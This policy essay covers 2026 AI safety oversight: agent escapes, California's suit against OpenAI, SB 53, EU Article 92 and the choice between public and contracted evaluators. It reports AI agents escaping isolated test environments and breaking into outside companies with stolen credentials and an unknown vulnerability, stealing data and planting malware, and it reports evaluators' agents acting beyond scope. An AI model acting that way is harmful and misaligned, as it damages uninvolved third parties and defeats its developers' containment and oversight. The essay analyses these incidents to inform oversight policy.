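In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, according to Freedman and Hadfield's *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026).

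The break-ins are a clear example of an externality, because the companies that suffered them had no part in the tests and little to gain from them. But they don't prove that the laboratory's incentives were weak, since careful firms have accidents too. Stronger evidence would be that the laboratory had warnings and carried on because stopping would have been expensive.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges something close to that. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that it misled the public about safety and that its testing is a public nuisance. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports the allegation that OpenAI kept testing increasingly powerful models despite evidence that its security could not reliably contain them. The complaint also says that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites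 in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If OpenAI knew about that before the July attack, it had a serious warning, but if it found out only afterwards, the failing was poor monitoring.

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. Anthropic's break-ins partly support that reply, and Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well. But if every laboratory has the problem, shared incentives are a more likely cause than one company's culture. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

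The complaint's most quoted claim is that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI supplied that number, and these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure also comes without the total number of test runs, which matters because 80 failures in a thousand runs would be alarming, while 80 in ten million might reflect unusually thorough logging. The count also depends on how closely a laboratory monitors its agents, and one that monitored them less closely would have reported fewer failures.

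In its suit, the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 episodes once against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial beside the illustrative $20bn gain from an early release. A court could count more violations, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. That demand and the possible court orders could affect OpenAI's decisions far more than the penalties.

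### A year of California's SB 53

Bonta brought neither claim under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a California law written for these companies that had been in force since 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the law's main duties. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500m must publish a safety framework, put it into practice and review it every year. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

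The definition of such an incident is narrow. It includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to get round its developer's safety controls. Agents that break into another company without hurting anyone may fall outside all four. OpenAI seems to have seen the gap, because in August it asked California to amend the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request for compulsory monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information.

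SB 53's maximum penalty is $1m per violation, so a laboratory would need 20,000 violations before its fines equalled the $20bn gain. The law is better judged by the information it makes laboratories disclose than by its deterrent effect. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, describes a similar purpose, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, government bodies check their claims, and the evidence informs later laws.

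A year after SB 53 passed, they found that California still had to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that government received enough information about serious incidents. They also treat basic choices as open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They still call the law a critical first step. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These ties are a reason to read their verdict with some care, though their criticisms run against the interests of both the laboratories and the state.

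Other critics are harsher about verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper from before the law took effect, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that the law delivers only a disclosure of intent. The Hugging Face case partly supports the prediction, since Bonta's office served its subpoena on OpenAI in October, about three months after OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack.

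Another weakness of self-written frameworks is that companies can rewrite them. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a materially changed framework within 30 days and to justify the change, but it does not require a list of what changed. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn of each material change. Such a reader would miss 64% of material changes on a strict standard, and 30% on a lenient one that gives credit for mentioning the general type of commitment. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies failed to identify 70% of the weakenings but only 52% of the strengthenings.

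One would expect that pattern if companies publicised good news and buried bad news. The evidence is not yet strong, because Zhu worked alone, a model from Anthropic's Claude family did most of the first coding, and no second person coded the commitments independently. He did publish the data, and when he re-examined doubtful cases, most of his corrections gave the company credit for partly mentioning the change. Those corrections lower the lenient figure but don't affect the strict one. The problem is easy to avoid if companies publish marked-up text, as Anthropic does.

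On 18 November, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a much stronger regime. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing from training onwards, widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not law, but they would replace much of SB 53's reliance on trust with verification.

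### Restraint that cost money

Laboratories have also made decisions that a purely selfish laboratory might not have made. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. It released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public only in June. Anthropic did this before the July incidents came to light, so it was not responding to a scandal. However, victims of a wave of cyberattacks could sue and customers could leave, and those are the conditions in which liability and reputation restrain a laboratory. Within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department also ordered it suspended on national security grounds, so at least one part of government was more cautious than Anthropic.

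Because of its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, Anthropic had also refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, and it lost the contract. This shows that a laboratory will sometimes accept a loss to keep to its principles. It is weak evidence of how a laboratory would act on extinction risk, where it might fall behind its competitors rather than lose one contract.

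Laboratories have sometimes volunteered bad news too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out a dangerous capability in new models, or that the models had set off early-warning alerts. Anthropic's disclosure of its three break-ins is better evidence, because nobody had detected them when they happened and the company could probably have kept quiet. The disclosure counts against the argument, although Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement made such incidents a public issue.

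OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training in August and September 2026, when every week mattered in their race. OpenAI also decided not to release its next Astra model because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to a headline carried with ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is the most impressive of these decisions, since OpenAI acted on a fault in an unreleased model. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and a company might withhold it for that reason alone.

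A pause can pay for itself even if a laboratory gives no weight to extinction. In the earlier illustration, an embarrassing incident costs a laboratory $200bn of business. If a $2bn pause reduces the chance of another such incident by 2 percentage points, it saves an expected $4bn, so the laboratory should pause. The savings are likely to be larger than usual after a public failure, when customers are nervous and prosecutors are asking questions.

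### Laboratories that ask for rules

Several laboratories have asked for regulation, which companies that wanted to be left alone would not normally do. OpenAI, for example, asked for SB 53 to be strengthened. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, were calling for standards to keep people in control of the future.

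These statements do not show that outside control is unnecessary. By June, Anthropic and OpenAI had already endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support one. But the Future of Life Institute notes that every such call depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None offered to stop first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

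Each laboratory may want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, which is the public good problem again. If so, the laboratories agree with Abaluck that their own incentives are too weak, and are asking someone to change them.

A cynic would say that laboratories' calls for binding rules commit them to little, or that the rules would help established companies because newcomers would find them harder to afford. Comparing what a laboratory says in general with what it does about a particular bill is the way to check. The institute's reviewers found a gap between reassuring public messages and lobbying at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Laboratories' responses to legislation in Congress will soon provide better evidence. In early December, Congress was considering three serious bills or drafts, all of which would let the government block dangerous models, so a laboratory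 that wants binding rules now has specific text to support.

### Why both sides can claim the same events

Most of the laboratories' visible restraint in 2026 came after an incident or under other outside pressure. OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors in the week that California sued it, and said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. Defenders of the laboratories can say that they learned quickly and made real sacrifices, while critics can attribute the same actions to public scrutiny.

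A pause after a public incident can be weak evidence that a laboratory's incentives are adequate, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer starts with a 50% belief that the incentives are adequate. After a public incident, a laboratory with adequate incentives pauses 90% of the time, and one with inadequate incentives pauses 60% of the time to protect its reputation. Seeing a pause should then raise the observer's belief only to 60%. A pause that nobody outside the laboratory had asked for would be much stronger evidence. If laboratories with adequate incentives made such pauses in 30% of years and the others in 3%, seeing one would raise the belief from 50% to 91%.

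Outsiders are least likely to hear about those decisions. A laboratory that abandons a dangerous experiment has no reason to announce it, and may not want rivals to know it had the idea. If outsiders hear of only one unprompted pause in five, a year with no reports of one should lower the belief from 50% to just 49%. If they heard of every such pause, a year with no reports would lower it to 42%.

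Risks that a laboratory quietly accepts are just as hard to see. Laboratories increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate research, and this use faces limited external oversight, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. If staff had taken serious risks during that period without an accident, the public would probably never have known. Freedman and Hadfield make the same complaint about the July incidents, which became public because the companies chose to disclose them. Both favour licensed verifiers, and Freedman runs an organisation that promotes them, but their complaint is valid even if one rejects that remedy.

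*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have signalled that they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. They would learn more if they also asked about decisions that ended without an incident, including how often safety staff recommended a delay, how often managers agreed, and what each delay cost. An operator with access to internal records could collect the same figures for every laboratory and check whether each decision came before or after anyone outside knew of the danger.

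## Giving the evaluators to a government agency

A government agency is the obvious body to collect those records, because a law can require every laboratory to hand them over. An agency is also one of the two operators Abaluck would accept.

### What an agency can do that others cannot

An invited assessor sees only what a laboratory agrees to show it. A laboratory with bad results could have dropped out of METR's pilot without the public knowing. A government agency with the legal power to inspect would not need the laboratory's consent.

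A government agency could also compare all the laboratories on the same terms. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic found its three break-ins among more than 140,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. Outsiders can't calculate such a rate for OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control without knowing the total number of runs. An agency could demand that total, set one definition of an incident and work out which laboratory contains its agents better.

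Governments also know things about threats that laboratories don't. CEPA, a foreign policy institute, supports involving state institutes in safety tests partly because they have access to national security information. Such information can improve a forecast of a biological attack, which depends on how often someone seriously tries and how often an attempt succeeds with a model's help. A laboratory's records mostly help estimate the chance of success, while intelligence about terrorist groups helps estimate the number of attempts. If one attempt in ten would succeed, an evaluator that assumes one attempt a year will forecast an annual risk of about 10%. If secret intelligence points to one attempt every ten years, the forecast falls to about 1%.

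An agency funded by taxes doesn't need the laboratories' business. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, expect an auditor chosen by the company it audits to be lenient because it wants to be chosen again. They would still fund public evaluators partly from industry fees, which are less of a problem if a laboratory has to pay them whatever the verdict.

An agency has the power to inspect only if a statute grants it, and a statute can grant the same power to a contractor. Two of the three best-known public evaluators don't have this power.

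### The British, American and European evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute has existed since November 2023. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute describes its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are, and says it has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. But no British law requires laboratories to give the institute access, so although it is a public body, it has only the access they agree to give.

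The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is in a similar position. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, tested whether frontier models could help malicious people cause catastrophic harm. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order on testing models with catastrophic cyber capabilities before release, but the tests are voluntary, according to X-Risk Daily's *Trump signs executive order establishing voluntary pre-deployment evaluations for frontier AI models* (2026).

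The centre's future now depends partly on a new body above it, the Super Intelligence Force. Trump created the force in October to coordinate federal work on AI, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. None of the four leaders Trump named comes from the Commerce Department. The force will also suggest ways to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents under existing legal authorities, so that part of its work seems unlikely to produce a new power to compel access.

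The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers on paper. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m. For a laboratory with $50bn in revenue, 3% is $1.5bn. That is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53, but far below the illustrative $20bn gain from an early release. The power to keep a model off the market should therefore deter a laboratory more than the fine.

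| Body | Power over laboratories | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None; laboratories admit it by agreement | Large team that tests models for dangerous capabilities |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None; testing is voluntary | Awaiting the Super Intelligence Force's report |
| EU AI Office | Can demand access; the Commission can fine, restrict or recall | Written questions sent; no announced evaluation under Article 92 |

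### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 92* comes closest to a legal basis for a public evaluator with inside access. It allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's answers to an information request are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the EU AI Act, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may talk to the developer about its internal testing before demanding access. The Commission can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts.

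Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the evaluators' access may include source code, model weights, the machines that host the model and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. This helps a forecaster because a laboratory that can see an evaluator's queries can work out what the evaluator is worried about.

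Even so, Article 92 would need changes to support Abaluck's scheme. It covers access to a particular model, and each demand must state its purpose and reasons, whereas his evaluators would read every laboratory's records continuously. A high forecast might not justify an order either. The regulation allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, but only if the Commission finds that the developer appears to have infringed the Act. A developer could comply with every rule and still have a model with a 3% forecast of disaster. The Commission also has broader powers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Nobody has tested whether a forecast alone would count as an extreme case.

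The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some legal experts think this exemption covers the July break-ins. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Even if the official is right, recursive self-improvement could happen entirely inside a laboratory, so an agency that has to wait for a release or an escape would start reading too late.

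So far the Commission has relied on requests for information. It sent the first formal ones in late August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes an Article 92 evaluation as the next step if the answers are insufficient. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents they had had and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but these gave no overall picture and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, better reporting forms won't solve the problem, and the office will need to read the logs itself.

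### What public bodies do themselves in other industries

Stein and colleagues looked for guidance in nine existing regimes. Eight were American and covered aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth was the EU's regime for large online platforms. For each, they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

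Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where mistakes could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking a company's claims was expensive and the information was sensitive. They were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market, since a public body can handle a small number of audits. Aviation and nuclear cybersecurity are the clearest cases. Private auditors do most of the auditing of radio devices, which are too numerous and varied for officials to check individually.

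For AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in testing for critical risks when the tests need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could, under public supervision, check a company's governance and security and run tests that only need a model's answers. A forecasting evaluator that reads code and research notes clearly belongs in the first group, but the paper also considers government-appointed specialists suitable for that work. It therefore supports Abaluck's view that laboratories should not choose their own evaluators, but doesn't decide between the agency and the contractor he suggests.

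The comparison also gives a rough idea of size. These are the numbers of staff at the public body in seven of the regimes, and the numbers after Stein and colleagues scaled them to a US AI industry with $25bn in revenue:

| Regime | Actual staff | Scaled to AI | Access to company information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | On demand |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | On demand |
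| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | On demand |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | If there is suspicion |
| Securities | 30 | Under 30 | Limited |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | Limited |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 | If there is suspicion |

They conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditors. They acknowledge that their scaling is crude. It scales 40 nuclear specialists up to as many as 2,000, and the result would quadruple if AI revenue did, even if there were still only a handful of laboratories. Their estimate that gathering the evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors is easier to use. At that rate, examining four threats at five laboratories simultaneously would take up to 240. AI evaluators might do much of the reading, but the agency would still need people to build them, secure them and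 check their work.

The study has two more serious limits. It describes who does the auditing but not whether the auditing works, and it could not establish how dangerous AI is. On its three-point scale of conditions that call for public involvement, AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, compared with 1.5 for securities and 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity. The recommendation depends on AI belonging near the top of its range, and whether it does is one of the things the evaluators are supposed to find out.

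### Slow starts and scarce specialists

Giving an agency real power can take years. The EU's AI Act came into force in mid-2024, but its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began two years later. The Commission adopted its detailed rules for evaluations on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before those powers began. The scientific panel that can prompt an evaluation first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Part of the delay was deliberate, to give companies time to prepare. But Abaluck's longest forecasts cover 12 months, so two successive forecasts would have expired before anyone could act on them.

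Britain avoided this delay by starting without a statute. Its institute hired staff and tested with the laboratories' consent, so it gained experience early but had no right to insist on testing. A new agency could also run a voluntary pilot while legislators work on its powers, provided that nobody presents the pilot's results as a full inspection.

Hiring may remain difficult long after the law is in place. Stein and colleagues used salaries to measure how rare an auditor's skills were, and put a nuclear cybersecurity analyst's salary at $122,000 a year. Leading laboratories pay experienced researchers several times that, which few civil service pay scales allow. One of the Super Intelligence Force's leaders runs the US Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, and so could do something about pay.

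The AI Office appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and hired a consortium of two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, and France's national testing laboratory to assess cyber risks. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the private firms should help create and update tests faster than state bodies could alone. Hiring outside help is sensible, but it makes the choice between an agency and a contractor less clear-cut, because an agency whose contractors build the tests, run them and interpret the results is mostly buying evaluations.

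Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. Before appointing an expert under Article 92, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and the four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI know the laboratories unusually well, and those agreements now count against them. The rule doesn't bar them automatically, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for expertise.

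### A change of government

An agency's mission can change faster than the risks it studies. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the US institute dropped "Safety" from its name later that year. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes a broader shift from safety to security in some countries. A new name doesn't necessarily harm the work, and research on cyberattacks and biological weapons counts as both safety and security. Research on loss of control fits a security agency less well, because there may be no enemy to defend against.

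The US institute's survival was in doubt after the 2024 election, though its capacity survived under another name. *On the US AI Safety Institute*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued for keeping the institute and increasing its funding because, it said, the government would otherwise have to rebuild the same capacity elsewhere. An interruption would harm a forecasting agency more than a testing laboratory, since a forecasting agency needs an unbroken series of forecasts and outcomes to show that its forecasts are accurate.

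Political leaders can also reject the premise of the work. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. An official whose forecast of disaster rose from 1% to 5% would have to report that number to a president who had publicly dismissed the subject. The official might still report 5%, but would clearly be tempted to find a reason to lower it to 2%.

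### The state's own stake

Governments have a better, though imperfect, incentive than laboratories to prevent extinction. In the earlier illustration, extinction costs the world $8,000tn at $1m a life. A US government that cared only about its own 340 million people would count $340tn of that, about 4%, while the laboratory counts 0.0125%. An early release that adds 0.1% to the risk would cost Americans $340bn in expected losses and bring the world about $900bn in benefits. This government would allow the release if Americans received more than 38% of those benefits, even though the world as a whole would lose. At the official value of $10m a life, the expected American loss would be $3.4tn, and the government would block the release.

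Rivalry between states can undo that restraint. In the racing model, teams cut back on safety when they regard a rival's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster, and a government is more likely than a company to see a foreign competitor's victory that way. The Super Intelligence Force's stated purpose is to keep America ahead. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high." A body with that aim is a poor place to put an evaluator whose forecasts may require American laboratories to stop.

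Governments also buy AI for their armed forces, which could distort an agency's assessments. Anthropic lost a contract in a dispute with the Defense Department over military use of its model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* records that on 12 June the government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order may have had nothing to do with the dispute. But if a government evaluator had supported it with a high forecast and kept its reasoning secret, outsiders could not have told whether the order addressed a real danger or punished the company. The opposite bias is just as possible, since a department that relies on a model won't welcome a forecast that could end its access.

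Read literally, that order would also shut out British and European evaluators who are not US citizens. An agency outside the United States therefore has to plan for the US government cutting off its access just when a model looks most dangerous. The Commission also has a conflict of interest, because it wants a European AI industry to grow while it polices mostly American companies.

### When the evaluator causes the harm

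In July 2026, agents in test runs by the UK AI Security Institute took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In October, according to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen said that four laboratories and independent organisations that evaluate models had lost control of AI agents. A public body that tests dangerous agents has the same containment problem as the company that made them. It has no commercial reason to take risks, but it also won't lose customers if something goes wrong, and people it harms may find it harder to sue a state than a company.

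Abaluck's evaluators should be less dangerous, because they only read files and have no outbound network connection. The risk comes back if the agency also runs its own tests to give the evaluators better evidence. The agency should keep the tests and the evaluators on separate machines and report its own accidents under the rules that apply to laboratories. If the EU uses its power to switch off a laboratory's logging, the developer can't see what the evaluators are doing. The Commission then has to keep a complete log of its own, or nobody will be able to reconstruct an accident.

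### When to choose an agency

A government agency is better suited to run forecasts that depend on state secrets or on material too dangerous to share widely, such as a model's detailed help with a biological weapon. It needs a legal right to examine models before release and funding that continues when the government changes. It should not report to officials who buy AI for the armed forces or promote the national industry. Without these conditions, an agency has few advantages over an invited assessor beyond its access to intelligence, and it faces several political problems that the assessor doesn't.

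The choice could also vary by forecast and change over time. An agency could keep the forecasts of biological attacks and leave release dates and benchmark scores to a contractor. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, medicine and several other fields, public bodies first learned from direct access to companies, then handed more of the auditing to private firms once the methods had become standard. The methods for forecasting from inside a laboratory are still far from standard.

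Whoever supervises the agency should watch for these signs that it is failing:

- **It learns of serious incidents from the press.** The AI Office already has, though it had held its powers for only three months when Virkkunen said so.
- **It keeps sending questions and never opens a model.** A power that an agency hasn't used after two or three serious incidents is unlikely to frighten anyone.
- **Its forecasts move with elections.** The agency should keep old versions of its evaluators and run them on new records. If the old version gives 3% and the new one 0.5%, the evaluator has changed, and the agency must explain why.
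- **It is kinder to the state's suppliers.** On questions that resolve often, such as minor security incidents, its forecasts should not be consistently too low for laboratories with military contracts and too high for the others.
- **Its staff can't challenge its contractors.** If nobody on the payroll can rerun an evaluation and dispute the result, the contractor is the real operator.

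## Giving the evaluators to a contractor or a licensed private body

A government that can't hire enough specialists can pay someone else to run the evaluators. Abaluck calls such an operator a third party, but the term is used much more broadly in debates about AI oversight. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) applies it to any outsider who assesses, evaluates, audits or verifies an AI system, regardless of who pays them or grants them access.

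### Four kinds of outsider

The government picks and pays a contractor, and gives it whatever access the law allows the government to share. The contract determines who may publish the findings, and US federal contracts normally let the government end them at its convenience. The consortium that assesses cyber risks for the EU's AI Office is a government contractor.

A licensed verifier works for the laboratory. The government decides which bodies may do the work, and the laboratory hires one of them.

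A foundation or a government pays a grant-funded nonprofit to develop methods or study a subject, usually without controlling its conclusions. But a grant doesn't give the nonprofit access to a laboratory, so it must rely on public material or wait for an invitation.

An invited assessor has received that invitation and works on the laboratory's terms. When the agreement runs out, the laboratory need not renew it.

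One organisation can fit two of these categories at once. The research nonprofit Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but it is an invited assessor there, and OpenAI decides what it sees. Anyone judging an operator should therefore ask separately who pays it, who gives it access and who can end its work.

The firm that is best at testing models is not necessarily the best one to run a forecasting evaluator, which analyses existing evidence. In a LessWrong post, Buck, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood, argues that such analysis takes quite different skills from generating facts, for example by testing whether a model can help with a weapon. He doubts that one organisation should do both.

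### What a contractor adds

The main advantage of a contractor is that it can pay researchers market salaries without any change to civil service pay scales. It can also start work as soon as both sides sign the contract. The government still chooses the contractor, so a laboratory can't pick a lenient one.

A government can also hire two contractors and compare their accuracy, which it can't do with a single in-house team. Suppose both contractors answer the same 50 questions each quarter about release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents. After a year the government can compare them on 200 questions and renew the contract of the more accurate one.

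Replacing a contractor can be difficult, though, because a forecaster earns trust through a long record on similar questions. If the contractor owns the evaluators, the government loses them when the contract ends. The contract should give the government the archive of forecasts, the software and instructions that make up each evaluator, and the right to let a successor run the evaluators.

Contracting out doesn't remove the political problems of an agency. A minister who dislikes a forecast may find it easier to let a contract lapse than to dismiss a civil servant, because a lapse needs no explanation. A contractor also has no legal power of its own, so it needs the laboratory's permission for access unless a statute lets the government pass on its own right of access, as Article 92 of the EU AI Act does for independent experts.

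### When an outside tester makes the mistake

Outside testers caused some of the accidents of 2026. According to an ITPro headline, "misconfigurations" by Irregular, a private AI testing firm, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A misconfiguration here is an error in setting up a test environment, such as the accidental internet connection behind Anthropic's three break-ins. The laboratories remain responsible for their own models, but watching the laboratories alone would not have prevented this error.

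Sharing a contractor makes it more likely that one error will affect every laboratory at once. Suppose any testing firm has a 2% chance each year of making a serious error that affects all its clients. If five laboratories each use a different firm, there is about a 10% chance that at least one laboratory is affected, and almost no chance that all five are. If they share one firm, there is a 2% chance of an error, which would affect all five. The expected number of affected laboratories is the same in both cases.

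The same concentration has an advantage for forecasts. If one operator overestimates every laboratory's risk by a factor of three, it still ranks them correctly, whereas five operators with different biases might not. But the trigger would then stop all five laboratories at a third of the intended risk level. A second operator that re-checks some of the forecasts would reveal the error.

Outside testing can also delay the news of an accident. In a statement on outside cyber evaluations, OpenAI reports that Britain's AI Security Institute told it on 3 August about a test, begun on 25 July, in which models from OpenAI and another laboratory had gone beyond the test's scope. The institute is a public body, so this problem can arise with public evaluators as well as private ones. The contract or statute governing any operator should set a deadline for reporting its own accidents, even if it does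 not yet understand them.

An operator that only reads records avoids most of this danger, which is a practical reason to follow Buck's distinction and hire different contractors to test dangerous agents and to make forecasts.

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is Congress's most developed plan for licensed verifiers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of the safety provisions in the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft under which verifiers' advice was not binding.

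The bill covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on larger ones:

| Category | Revenue, last 36 months | AI development spending, last 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50m | At least $1bn | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance |
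| Very large frontier developer | Over $5bn | At least $10bn | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A company has to pass both the spending and the revenue threshold to enter a category. A laboratory that had spent $30bn in three years but earned only $4bn would need no verifier. One that sold nothing and spent all its money on building a self-improving system would not even count as large. The bill lets officials raise these thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could close the gap. Extinction risk doesn't depend on revenue, so a forecasting scheme should choose which companies to cover by computing power, spending or capability alone.

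In other respects the bill is broader than California's SB 53. Its list of critical safety incidents includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably qualify. But the 72 hours start when the developer learns the facts, so if an outside tester takes a week to tell the laboratory, the government may hear about the incident a week later than it otherwise would.

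### Getting and losing a licence

The Commerce Department would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security to license the verifiers. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe and check corrective action, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find every element adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

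That finding is hard to make in a young field. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are notoriously difficult to build, and that people disagree about what the key risks are. If officials took "ensure" literally, they might license nobody. They would more likely accept a respectable plan, and the licence would then show that a verifier was competent by current standards, which is less than the statute implies.

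The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the verifier's plan is materially misleading, if the verifier departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if it loses its independence, if its methods become obsolete or if it fails in its legal duties. The verifier also loses its licence if models it verified turn out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the laboratory failed to carry out.

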